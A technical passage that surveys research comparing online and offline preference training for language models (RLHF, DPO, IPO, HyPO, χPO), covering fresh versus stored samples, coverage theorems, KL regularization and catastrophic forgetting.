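Pessimism also has drawbacks. Taking the minimum score can hold back good responses that one model underrates, and full ensembles multiply the memory and computation needed for scoring. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a measure of uncertainty that needs less memory and computation and can be added to a single trained reward model. Any such measure still has to indicate uncertainty about the responses that the reward model gets wrong.

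## Experiments that change the samples but add no human labels

Training directly on the labeled pairs avoids a frozen reward model's errors on fresh samples. To test whether resampling is still worthwhile, researchers must change the source of the responses and nothing else. Comparisons of PPO with DPO usually change other things too. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), for example, both methods start from the same preference data, but PPO uses a different loss as well as fresh samples, and it can use a separate set of prompts.

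### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues kept the loss fixed. They simulated human judgment with a gold model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done, and ran the experiment in five steps:

1. They fitted a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters to the original labels of a public dataset. This model reads two responses and predicts which one is better.
2. They relabeled the dataset's pairs with the gold model.
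3. They trained a policy with 770 million parameters to imitate both responses in every pair, so that it could write similar text. This was the reference policy.
4. In the offline arm, they trained the policy directly on the relabeled pairs.
5. In the online arm, they fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same relabeled pairs, froze it, and used it to rank fresh pairs at each step.

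Both arms used identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one:

$$\Big(\beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c) - \beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

The loss is zero when the gap between the two logarithms equals $1/(2\beta)$. At their usual setting of $\beta = 0.1$, the target gap is 5, so training is meant to multiply the chosen response's odds against the rejected one by about 150 and no more.

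The researchers repeated the experiment on four datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's separate helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. The online arm used the same settings throughout and trained for 4,000 steps with 32 fresh pairs per step, or 128,000 pairs in all. For the offline arm, they tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$ and trained for up to 20,000 steps, which gave it the advantage in tuning.

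To measure quality, they had the gold model compare each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong baseline, a policy trained online against the gold model. They plotted the win rate against the reverse KL from the reference policy. In both arms, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL increased. At a given KL, the online arm generally had the higher win rate, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference in peaks was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two datasets.

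The two arms here share a loss, so KL suits this comparison better than it suited best-of-n against reinforcement learning, where it was a poor scale. The difference in peak win rate does not depend on KL. KL also does not account for compute, and the online arm uses more of it because it has to generate text and fit an extra model.

The simulated judge is a more serious limitation. The frozen preference model and the gold model are both T5 models, and the smaller preference model may predict the larger gold model's judgments on new text more easily than it would predict people's. If so, the experiment overstates how much online training can gain from real human labels. Tang and colleagues also took all prompts from the training data, so the results provide little evidence about prompts the policy has never seen. They note that their models were not state of the art.

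### Replaying the online run

Fresh samples outnumber stored ones, come from many versions of the policy, and are labeled by a preference model. To separate the effects of these properties from that of freshness, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and trained a new copy of the reference policy on the saved data.

When the batches were kept in their original order, the new copy went through the same updates as the online policy and ended with similar performance. This is expected mathematically, since both runs start from the same parameters and process the same batches. But leaving out even one or two batches made the learning curves diverge sharply.

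The researchers then shuffled the saved pairs. The new policy still trained on the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy had, but a pair written near the end of the original run might now appear at the beginning. The shuffle therefore tests how much it matters that the responses in a batch match what the policy would write at that moment. Overall, the shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training. It had the online run's wider variety of responses and its preference model labels, so neither was enough to explain the online advantage.

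Shuffling also moves some weak early responses to the end of training, where they might undo progress. Tang and colleagues therefore built another offline dataset in which the finished online policy wrote both responses in every pair and the gold model labeled them. This run had high-quality responses and new gold labels, which the online arm never received, but its policy improved only slightly on the reference policy.

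The theory behind IPO predicts a better result, but it assumes that the training data cover every possible response. The finished policy covers only a small part of that range, and the reference policy would rarely produce much of its output. Learning which of two unfamiliar responses is better may change little about what the policy usually produces. Results from the other datasets fit this explanation. Pairing a response from the reference policy with one from step 800 of the online run worked much better than pairing responses from steps 800 and 4,000, although both kinds of pair contrasted strongly.

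The order of the data mattered less in three situations. On Chat Arena, the shuffled run came close to the online run, so having the right responses may be nearly enough there. With a different loss, which trains the policy to imitate the better of two responses, the shuffled run matched the online run on the other datasets too. Third, when Tang and colleagues trained larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, with the same frozen preference model, the gap between online and shuffled training narrowed on two of the three datasets they tested. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed much more slowly, and the data do not show whether it would eventually close.

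So how much fresh samples help depends on the loss and the size of the policy. The shuffled dataset is still not a practical substitute for an online run, because a developer has to complete one to get it.

### Ranking responses and writing them

A policy trained with DPO or IPO can also act as a classifier: given two responses, it predicts that the better one is whichever became more likely, relative to its starting probability, during training. One possible reason online training does better than offline training is that a separate preference model is a better classifier than the offline policy and so provides a better signal.

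Tang and colleagues confirmed the first half of this idea. The preference models classified 70 to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. But among the offline policies, better classification was not associated with a higher win rate. The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they classified the stored pairs slightly worse than chance.

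The difference arises because offline training keeps using the same pairs, while online training uses new pairs as the policy changes. The offline policy gradually learns to rank its fixed set. The online policy has no fixed set to learn, and each update shifts probability between responses it currently writes, which directly changes its output.

The log-probability of the chosen stored responses fell in every arm, most of all in the offline one. This is the preference displacement described earlier, and it supports Lambert's suggestion that the problem is smaller in methods that use fresh samples. But the effect depends on the data. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar and colleagues found that offline DPO lowered the probability of both responses with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model and pairs written by different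 chatbots, it raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one.

### New responses and new prompts

Both arms of the main T5 experiment used the same prompts, so new prompts cannot explain its result. In standard RLHF, new responses and new prompts are often introduced together. Li, Xu and Yu (2023) separated them in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*.

They divide a policy's shortfall from the best possible policy into three sources. The reward model may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon_r$. The prompts in the dataset may misrepresent the full range of prompts, which adds an error of up to $\varepsilon_s$. And a couple of stored responses per prompt give only a rough estimate of how the policy performs on that prompt, with an error of up to $\varepsilon_a$. With no KL penalty, the shortfall is at most

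$$2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a \ \text{ with stored responses}, \qquad 2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s \ \text{ with the policy's own}.$$

Resampling removes $\varepsilon_a$ and requires only computation, while extra unlabeled prompts reduce $\varepsilon_s$. Neither affects $\varepsilon_r$, which only more or better labels can reduce. These are upper limits, so lowering them does not guarantee a smaller shortfall.

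Li and colleagues then tested the idea on contextual bandits, small decision problems in which a number or a list of numbers stands in for the prompt and one of 4 or 10 actions stands in for the response. The linear tasks had 20 labeled comparisons and the neural-network task had 50. The table gives the average shortfall in reward. The last column shows results with ten times as many new prompts as labeled ones.

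| Task | DPO on stored pairs | New responses, same prompts | New responses, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, policy and reward model share features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

In the linear tasks, new responses account for 83% and 93% of the total improvement. In the neural task, they account for only 45%, and new prompts account for the rest. Most of the benefit of new prompts came from the first doubling, which reduced the shortfall to 0.197.

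These problems are much simpler than language. They have so few actions that Li and colleagues could average over all of them exactly. The researchers also collected the labels by choosing actions uniformly at random, so no action was rare. The results show that new responses can help on their own, but not what share of the benefit to expect in a language model.

### Where the good responses are

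Fresh samples should matter more when the policy has to move far from its starting point. Tajwar and colleagues tested this with artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on the length of a response. Because they wrote the rule, they knew the true quality of every response without a gold model. They still trained the policy against a reward model learned from labeled pairs.

In one task, shorter was always better, so the reference policy rarely wrote the best responses. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the reference policy already produced often. The experiments varied freshness by changing how many responses the policy wrote before training on them, from 64 to 256. Every update used 64 responses, so with 256, the last update in each round used responses that were three updates old.

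When shorter responses were better, PPO learned faster and reached better results with fresher responses. When the target was the average length, freshness made no consistent difference. In a harder version of the short-response task, 95% of the stored responses were cut to short lengths, so that the labeled data no longer resembled the reference policy's output. Fresher samples had a larger advantage in imputed reward in this version.

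They also compared DPO on stored pairs with DPO on fresh pairs ranked by the reward model, which is close to the T5 comparison. Training on fresh pairs was faster and ended with better results in both short-response tasks. In the average-length task, all the methods performed about equally well.

Resampling should therefore help less when the reference policy already gives good answers often. Length is a very simple kind of quality, but one check used more realistic instructions from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated preferences. In that check, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy earned higher gold scores when its samples were fresher, with both REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression.

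### How fresh a sample must be

Tang and colleagues found light shuffling harmless, so samples need not be perfectly fresh. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured more directly how much staleness training can tolerate. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts. A 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels, and they fitted a second reward model to those labels and then froze it. The policy wrote enough responses for $N$ updates, trained on them, and only then wrote more. At $N = 1$ every response was fresh. Every run had 256 updates, so at $N = 64$ the policy wrote new responses only four times.

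With PPO and a 410-million-parameter policy, the win rate was highest at $N = 1$, almost as high at $N = 2$, and fell steadily as $N$ grew. But the runs all followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL. Stale samples seemed to slow the policy's progress along that curve, whereas the fixed datasets in the T5 experiment put the policy on a lower curve. Longer training might therefore recover some of the loss from moderate staleness.

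The loss strongly affected how well training tolerated older samples. PPO did best with completely fresh samples but deteriorated quickly as they aged. Online DPO was the most tolerant and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Because Online DPO draws two responses per prompt and PPO draws one, Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested a method that draws two and imitates the better one. It was not tolerant, which suggests that Online DPO's tolerance comes from contrasting the two responses.

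Larger policies were also more robust to stale samples. With a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, even the run at $N = 64$ ended close to the best result. Enlarging the reward model did not have this effect.

This tolerance matters for systems that generate samples and update the model on separate machines. With samples one step old, Noukhovitch and colleagues matched fully synchronized training at every model size they tried. The largest test trained Llama 3.1 8B as a general assistant. Both versions beat human-written answers in 57.2% of comparisons, up from 31.8% before training, and the version with older samples took 38% less time. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and had also supplied the reward model's labels, so the two versions are equivalent by GPT-4o's standard, which may differ from that of human readers.

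### When stored responses worked better

In the T5 experiment, the reference policy had learned to imitate the stored responses, so those responses were about as good as its own. Many preference datasets, however, contain text from much stronger models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that such data can be more useful than a policy's own samples.

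The static pairs came from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses by many different models. For the on-policy pairs, the model under training answered the same prompts. PairRM, an existing model that ranks responses, labeled both kinds of pair, and both runs used DPO. The labeling therefore differed less between the two runs than in the T5 experiment. However, the model generated new pairs once per round instead of at every step, so the pairs became less on-policy as the round went on.

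The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own responses to the static ones before the round began.

| Model at the start of the round | Before | After static pairs | After own pairs | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% | 40% |
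| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 23% |
| Zephyr, after a round on static pairs | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 66% |
| Zephyr, after a round on its own pairs | 13.7% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 58% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own samples as from static data. Zephyr (here the version before preference training) gained only 0.4 times as much from its own samples as from static data in the first round, but four times as much after a round on static data. It reached 33.3% when trained on static pairs first and then on its own samples, compared with 19.2% after two rounds on its own samples.

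Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of alignment. In the first, preference injection, the model has learned too little about the judge's preferences to find good responses by itself, and it benefits from varied examples. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it can already write good responses and benefits from high-quality ones. To tell which stage a model is in, they have the judge compare the model's own responses with the static ones. If the judge prefers the model's own responses more than half the time, the model has reached the second stage and should train on them.

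This rule picked the better data in eight of nine comparisons with these three models; the exception is in the last row of the table. It also fit the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. But many of the differences among the weaker models were below one point on a fairly small benchmark, so some of this agreement could be chance. The pattern also did not hold in one case with another loss, SLiC-HF. Llama-3 reached 28.9% after a round on static pairs, then fell to 12.7% after a second round on its own samples.

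Sun and colleagues found evidence that Zephyr was not simply learning to copy better writers. They trained it on pairs written by Llama-3, which were higher in quality than the UltraFeedback responses but less varied. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as its own samples did and less than half as much as UltraFeedback did. In the second round, after static training, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback. Quality alone therefore does not explain the first-round results. The difference in variety is a plausible reason, though the two datasets probably differ in other ways as well.

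These results are compatible with the online advantage in the T5 experiment. A policy can only sample responses it is already able to write, and a judge can only choose among those samples. If the stored data contain useful responses that the policy can't write, fresh samples may not make up for discarding them.

### Fresh rejected responses

A developer can also keep good stored responses and use the policy's own samples only as the rejected response in each pair. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, using an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 project. A 27-billion-parameter reward model scored all the responses, so the source of the labels again stayed the same.

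The first experiment varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses in the stored pairs separately. With the worst response always as the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. With the best response always as the chosen one, changing the quality of the rejected response moved the win rate by only about 3 percentage points.

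They then mixed in rejected responses that the model itself had written, which made up 10% or 20% of the data. The win rate rose from 34.5% to about 39% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to about 27.5% when they were poor. With good chosen responses, the mixture also lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by about 2 points.

In the extreme version, every chosen response is a fixed, high-quality one and the current policy writes every rejected response during training. Pan and colleagues show that DPO then becomes almost the same as imitating the chosen responses. For small $\beta$, the update for each pair is close to

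$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm of this ratio is a difference of two terms, one for each response. When $y_r$ comes from the current policy, the gradient of its term averages to

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. The rejected responses cancel out on average, which leaves the update for imitating $y_c$. The next term in the approximation is a reverse KL penalty with weight $\beta^2/4$. The approximation gets worse as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows, but it predicted the experiment well. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of online DPO reached 37.6% and plain imitation 35.8%, and on a smaller dataset the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%.

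The fresh samples add so little here because each one, however good, is labeled worse than the stored response. The policy therefore never learns which of its own responses are better. In the online arm of the T5 experiment, by contrast, the frozen preference model ranked two fresh responses against each other. Without such a ranking, fresh samples mainly contribute the KL penalty.

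## Using fresh samples only for regularization

The KL penalty needs no preference labels. A developer can compute it for a given response from the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to that response. HyPO (hybrid preference optimization) uses fresh samples only for this penalty. The policy learns what people prefer from old labeled pairs, through the DPO loss. If HyPO does better than DPO, fresh samples can be useful even when no person or model judges them.

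### Why the policy has to write the responses

Forward KL, unlike reverse KL, averages over the reference policy's responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The reference policy never changes, so one stored set of its responses is enough to estimate forward KL throughout training. Reverse KL is estimated from the current policy's responses, so it requires new ones as the policy is updated. A developer could in principle reweight the stored responses by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead, but this fails when the policy often generates responses that the stored set lacks.

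Suppose the reference policy gives two equally good responses a probability of almost 0.5 each, and a third, unlabeled response a probability of one in a million. Annotators compare the first two and split evenly. The DPO loss on this pair is then lowest when the log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's is the same for both responses. The reference policy itself meets this condition, and so does a policy with probabilities 0.4524, 0.4524 and 0.0952, because it lowers the first two by the same factor. Both policies have a loss of $\log 2$, although the second produces the third response about 95,000 times as often.

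The table keeps that second policy fixed and varies how rare the third response was under the reference policy.

| Reference probability of the third response | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| one in a million | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| one in a trillion | 0.10 | 2.32 |
| zero | 0.10 | infinite |

The two common responses lose about a tenth of their probability. Forward KL reflects this loss but hardly depends on where the probability went, whereas reverse KL grows as the third response becomes less likely under the reference policy.

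The third response makes up about one in ten fresh samples, so a batch of 64 would almost certainly include it. Only about one in 16,000 batches of 64 reference responses would include it. The fresh sample shows that the policy has started producing a response the reference policy almost never produced, though not whether that response is good or bad. The DPO loss does not reflect this change.

### Two coverage conditions

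Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, generalize this example into a comparison of DPO and RLHF. They use *coverage*, the extent to which one distribution of responses includes those another policy would produce, and measure it by the largest ratio between the two probabilities. In their analysis the reference policy writes the labeled responses. Global coverage requires

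$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The weaker condition, coverage within a KL ball, bounds the same ratio by $C_K$, but only for policies whose reverse KL from the reference policy is at most $K$.

Global coverage is a very strong requirement. If "every policy" includes one that always writes the same response, the reference policy must give each possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{249}$ texts of 53 tokens, the maximum summary length in the experiments below, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ would have to be at least that large. The constant is finite because a language model gives every text a positive probability, but it is too large for a guarantee that contains it to be useful in practice.

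Both of the main theorems start from scores that are accurate on the reference policy's responses, with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. For RLHF these are the reward model's scores. For DPO they are the implicit scores, $\beta h_\pi + \beta \log Z$. Let $J$ be the true average score minus the KL penalty, and $\pi^*$ the policy that maximizes it. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \le O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_K\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big) \ \text{ with } K = 2R/\beta,$$

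where $R$ is the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can give.

The two proofs use the same argument. A trained policy falls short of $\pi^*$ only if the scores are wrong about the difference between a response from $\pi^*$ and a response from the trained policy. But the scores are known to be accurate only on the reference policy's responses. On other responses, the error can be larger by a factor of up to the coverage ratio, so the ratio multiplies $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in the result. For RLHF with bounded scores, the ratio has to account only for policies inside the KL ball, because training cannot produce a policy outside it. DPO can produce any policy, so the ratio in its proof has to account for all of them.

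The RLHF policy stays inside the ball because it maximizes average imputed score minus $\beta$ times the KL, and the reference policy, which has a KL of zero, is one of the candidates. Its average score must therefore exceed the reference policy's by at least $\beta$ times its KL. Since every score lies between $-R$ and $R$, this difference is at most $2R$, so the KL is at most $2R/\beta$.

DPO has no such limit when coverage is incomplete. Song and colleagues prove that if the reference policy never generates some response, at least one policy has accurate implicit scores but a $J$ of minus infinity. Their construction is the last row of the table above. The implicit scores of the two common responses are each too low by 0.1, a mean squared error of only 0.01, and the probability those responses lose goes to the one that the reference policy never generates. Song and colleagues prove a similar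 result for IPO and conjecture that it holds for other methods that train on stored pairs.

These worst-case proofs show that a bad policy can be consistent with the labels, but not how often training produces one. The value of minus infinity also comes entirely from the KL term in $J$, so it would be the same even if the uncovered response were excellent. DPO has no information about that response, and $J$ penalizes that lack.

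The assumption of bounded scores also matters. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same example if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, and they see no equally natural way to bound DPO's implicit scores. In the one-in-a-million example with $\beta = 1$, bounding the scores between −1 and 1 means the RLHF policy can raise the third response's probability to at most about 7 in a million. Staying inside a KL ball would not ensure this, since the policy that writes the third response a tenth of the time has a KL of only 1.

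DPO can move probability from labeled responses to good or bad unlabeled ones, depending on how it generalizes. In a synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues described 100 responses by 16 numerical features and generated preferences among the first 50. Both DPO and on-policy training raised the probability of the best response, which had no labels, while the probability of the preferred labeled responses fell. When they removed the shared features, so that a label on one response gave no information about any other, DPO still raised the average probability of unlabeled responses, regardless of their quality.

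### How HyPO works

The theory suggests a remedy for DPO, which is to discard every policy with a reverse KL above $2R/\beta$ and then choose the one that best fits the labels. Nobody can search all policies like this, and the right $R$ is unknown. HyPO replaces the strict limit with a penalty of adjustable strength $\lambda$, and minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Each training step has five parts:

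1. Draw a batch of stored, labeled pairs.
2. Compute the DPO loss on them.
3. Draw prompts from the dataset and have the current policy write responses to them.
4. For each new response, compute $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, treat it as a fixed number, and multiply it by $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Add up the results.
5. Update the parameters to reduce the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times that sum.

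The fourth line looks odd because the sum is not itself an estimate of the KL. It is built to have the right gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Letting the log-ratio vary as well would add a term that averages to zero, since probabilities always sum to one. The step is REINFORCE with the log-ratio as a cost. In the example, the third response has a log-ratio of 11.5 and the other two have −0.1. Subtracting the average of 1.0 as a baseline gives costs of 10.5 and −1.1, so an update makes the third response less likely and the other two more likely. Song and colleagues draw two responses per prompt and use each one's log-ratio as the baseline for the other.

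DPO has a KL coefficient, $\beta$, but it acts only through the stored pairs. HyPO applies a KL penalty to text generated by the current policy. It needs no reward model and no network to predict the baseline, but generating text takes time. In the summarization experiment, DPO training took one to two hours and HyPO training took four to five.

### What the unlabeled samples added

The summarization experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries with human preferences. Song and colleagues trained two sizes of Pythia, an open model family, for one pass over the labeled pairs with three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries of 600 posts.

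| Policy | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

KL falls by far more than it varies between seeds. The larger model's win rate clearly improves, by about six points with standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.9. The smaller model's improves by about four points, but the standard deviations are near 2.5 in both arms, so some of the gain could be chance. HyPO also kept the larger model closer to the reference policy than DPO did when training ran for five passes instead of one.

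This is good evidence that fresh samples can help without labels, though other changes might also have worked. The settings list only one $\beta$ for DPO, 0.05, and a larger value would also have lowered the KL. The results also lie outside the range where the theorem is useful. A reverse KL of 49 means the log-ratio averages 49 over the policy's summaries, so the largest ratio is at least $e^{49}$, or about $10^{21}$. A guarantee multiplied by that constant cannot explain a six-point gain. The mechanism proposed in the theory is plausible, but the experiment supports it only qualitatively.

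The chat experiment is a less pure test because HyPO also penalized the fresh responses for their length. That penalty is a judgment about what makes a response good, even though no annotator made it, and its effect cannot be separated from that of the KL penalty in these results. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations graded out of 10, the average fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but only to 8.09 with HyPO. The average over five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was 65.3 with DPO and 65.5 with HyPO. Training took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

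HyPO's win rate on summaries remains below PPO's. PPO also scores its fresh samples, so the comparison suggests that the penalty accounts for only part of the benefit of sampling. Song and colleagues draw the same conclusion. One of their hypotheses is that a separate reward model generalizes better than DPO's implicit scores.

### Regularizing without fresh samples

If DPO's main flaw is weak regularization, a better penalty might fix it using only stored data. One proposal adds a term that trains the model to imitate the reference policy's responses, which amounts to penalizing forward KL. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this does not give the guarantee they want unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property that language models lack.

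Their own method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one part of the DPO loss. Where DPO uses the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm, and clips the resulting difference between the two responses. This corresponds to adding a penalty based on the average of the ratio itself:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

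$C^\pi$ is 1 for a policy identical to the reference. It is about 9,000 for the policy that writes the one-in-a-million response a tenth of the time, although that policy's reverse KL is only 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, the best KL-penalized policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{20}$, or 485 million. With the χPO penalty, the largest factor is roughly 21.

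The stronger penalty matters most when the scores for rare responses are wrong. In one construction from Huang and colleagues, the reference policy produces a decent response, worth 0.5, 50% of the time, a worthless response 40% of the time, and two rare responses 5% of the time each. The developer knows that one rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. The labeled pairs happen to include neither, and the fitted scores swap them. At $\beta = 0.2$, DPO raises the probability of the worthless rare response to 53% and lowers that of the decent response to 44%, so the average true value falls from 0.30 to 0.22. χPO raises the worthless rare response to only 15% and the decent one to 70%, and the average true value rises to 0.36.

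Tuning $\beta$ reduces the difference, with DPO reaching about 0.34 in this example at its best value. But Huang and colleagues show that the gap between the two methods at their best settings widens as the dataset grows and the rare responses become rarer.

Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy $\pi'$. With $n$ labeled pairs, rewards between 0 and $R$, and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the shortfall in true reward is at most about

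$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'} \log |\Pi|}{n}}$$

when $\beta$ suits the comparison. The coverage term involves only $\pi'$. χPO should therefore do nearly as well as any policy whose responses are common in the data, however badly the data cover everything else. This is stronger than the result for RLHF, which requires coverage of every policy in a KL ball, and it uses no fresh samples at all.

The constant $V$ plays the same role as the bounded scores of Song and colleagues. It limits how much the implicit scores of two responses to one prompt can differ, for every policy under consideration. The one-in-a-million example shows why the theorem requires this limit. The χPO loss on the labeled pair is also $\log 2$ for both policies, because both ratios fell equally and clipping a difference of zero leaves it at zero. The theorem excludes the second policy because its implicit scores differ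 by about 95,000, far more than any sensible $V$. Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption has no downside in theory, since a developer could discard the offending policies beforehand. With a real language model, discarding them is as hard as the filtering that HyPO approximates with fresh samples.

They tested χPO on TL;DR with a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge.

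| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods are indistinguishable at the usual settings, shown in the first row. χPO better tolerates long training and a small $\beta$, and it stays closer to the reference policy at the same $\beta$. The win rates are not comparable with HyPO's because the models and judges differ, and neither paper tests χPO against HyPO. It is unknown how much of HyPO's gain a better offline penalty would capture.

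SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, is harder to reconcile with the coverage argument. Its loss omits the reference policy, yet it still does well on chat benchmarks, so high scores on them evidently don't require a KL penalty in either direction. But these scores don't measure what else has changed in the model.

### Coverage and variety

Tang and colleagues list "data coverage" among the explanations that failed to account for the advantage of online training. By "coverage" they mean the variety of the responses, which the shuffled replay showed was not enough, so their finding need not contradict the coverage theorems.

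In the theorems, coverage depends on both the data and the particular policy, so a varied dataset can still fail to cover it. In the example, a million different reference responses might lack the one response that the policy has begun to overproduce. Even a narrow dataset fully covers a policy that produces only the responses in it.

The replayed data covered the original online run well in this second sense, since they contained responses from every version of its policy. But the shuffled run trained a different policy, which could drift toward responses that neither the original run nor its saved data contained. Fresh samples reflect such a drift automatically because the current policy generates them, while a fixed dataset can't, however varied it is. The two findings are therefore compatible, but they do not confirm each other, because Tang and colleagues did not measure probability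 ratios and the theorems assume that the reference policy generated the data.

### Keeping old abilities

Training on a new task often damages abilities the model already had, an effect known as *catastrophic forgetting*. If fresh samples keep a policy near its starting point, they should also reduce forgetting. Two studies from 2025 tested this on tasks such as arithmetic, where the labels come from a program that checks the answers rather than from human preferences.

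In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some by imitating stored answers and others by using GRPO on fresh samples, with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. With reinforcement learning, performance on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved, while models trained by imitation lost old skills as they gained the new one.

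A comparison on the science task showed that the cause was whether the responses were fresh, rather than whether training also pushed down wrong answers. GRPO uses fresh responses and pushes down wrong answers. A simpler method that trains only on the policy's own correct answers, without pushing down wrong ones, behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which pushes down wrong answers but trains on stored responses, behaved like plain imitation, with a larger KL and more forgetting.

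Forward KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% with language models. In the image task, any digit of the same parity (odd or even) as the one shown counted as correct, so Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the correct labels closest to what the model already predicted. Training on those stored labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fresh sampling is thus one way to find targets near the model's existing predictions, and it is useful for language because nobody can calculate the nearest targets directly.

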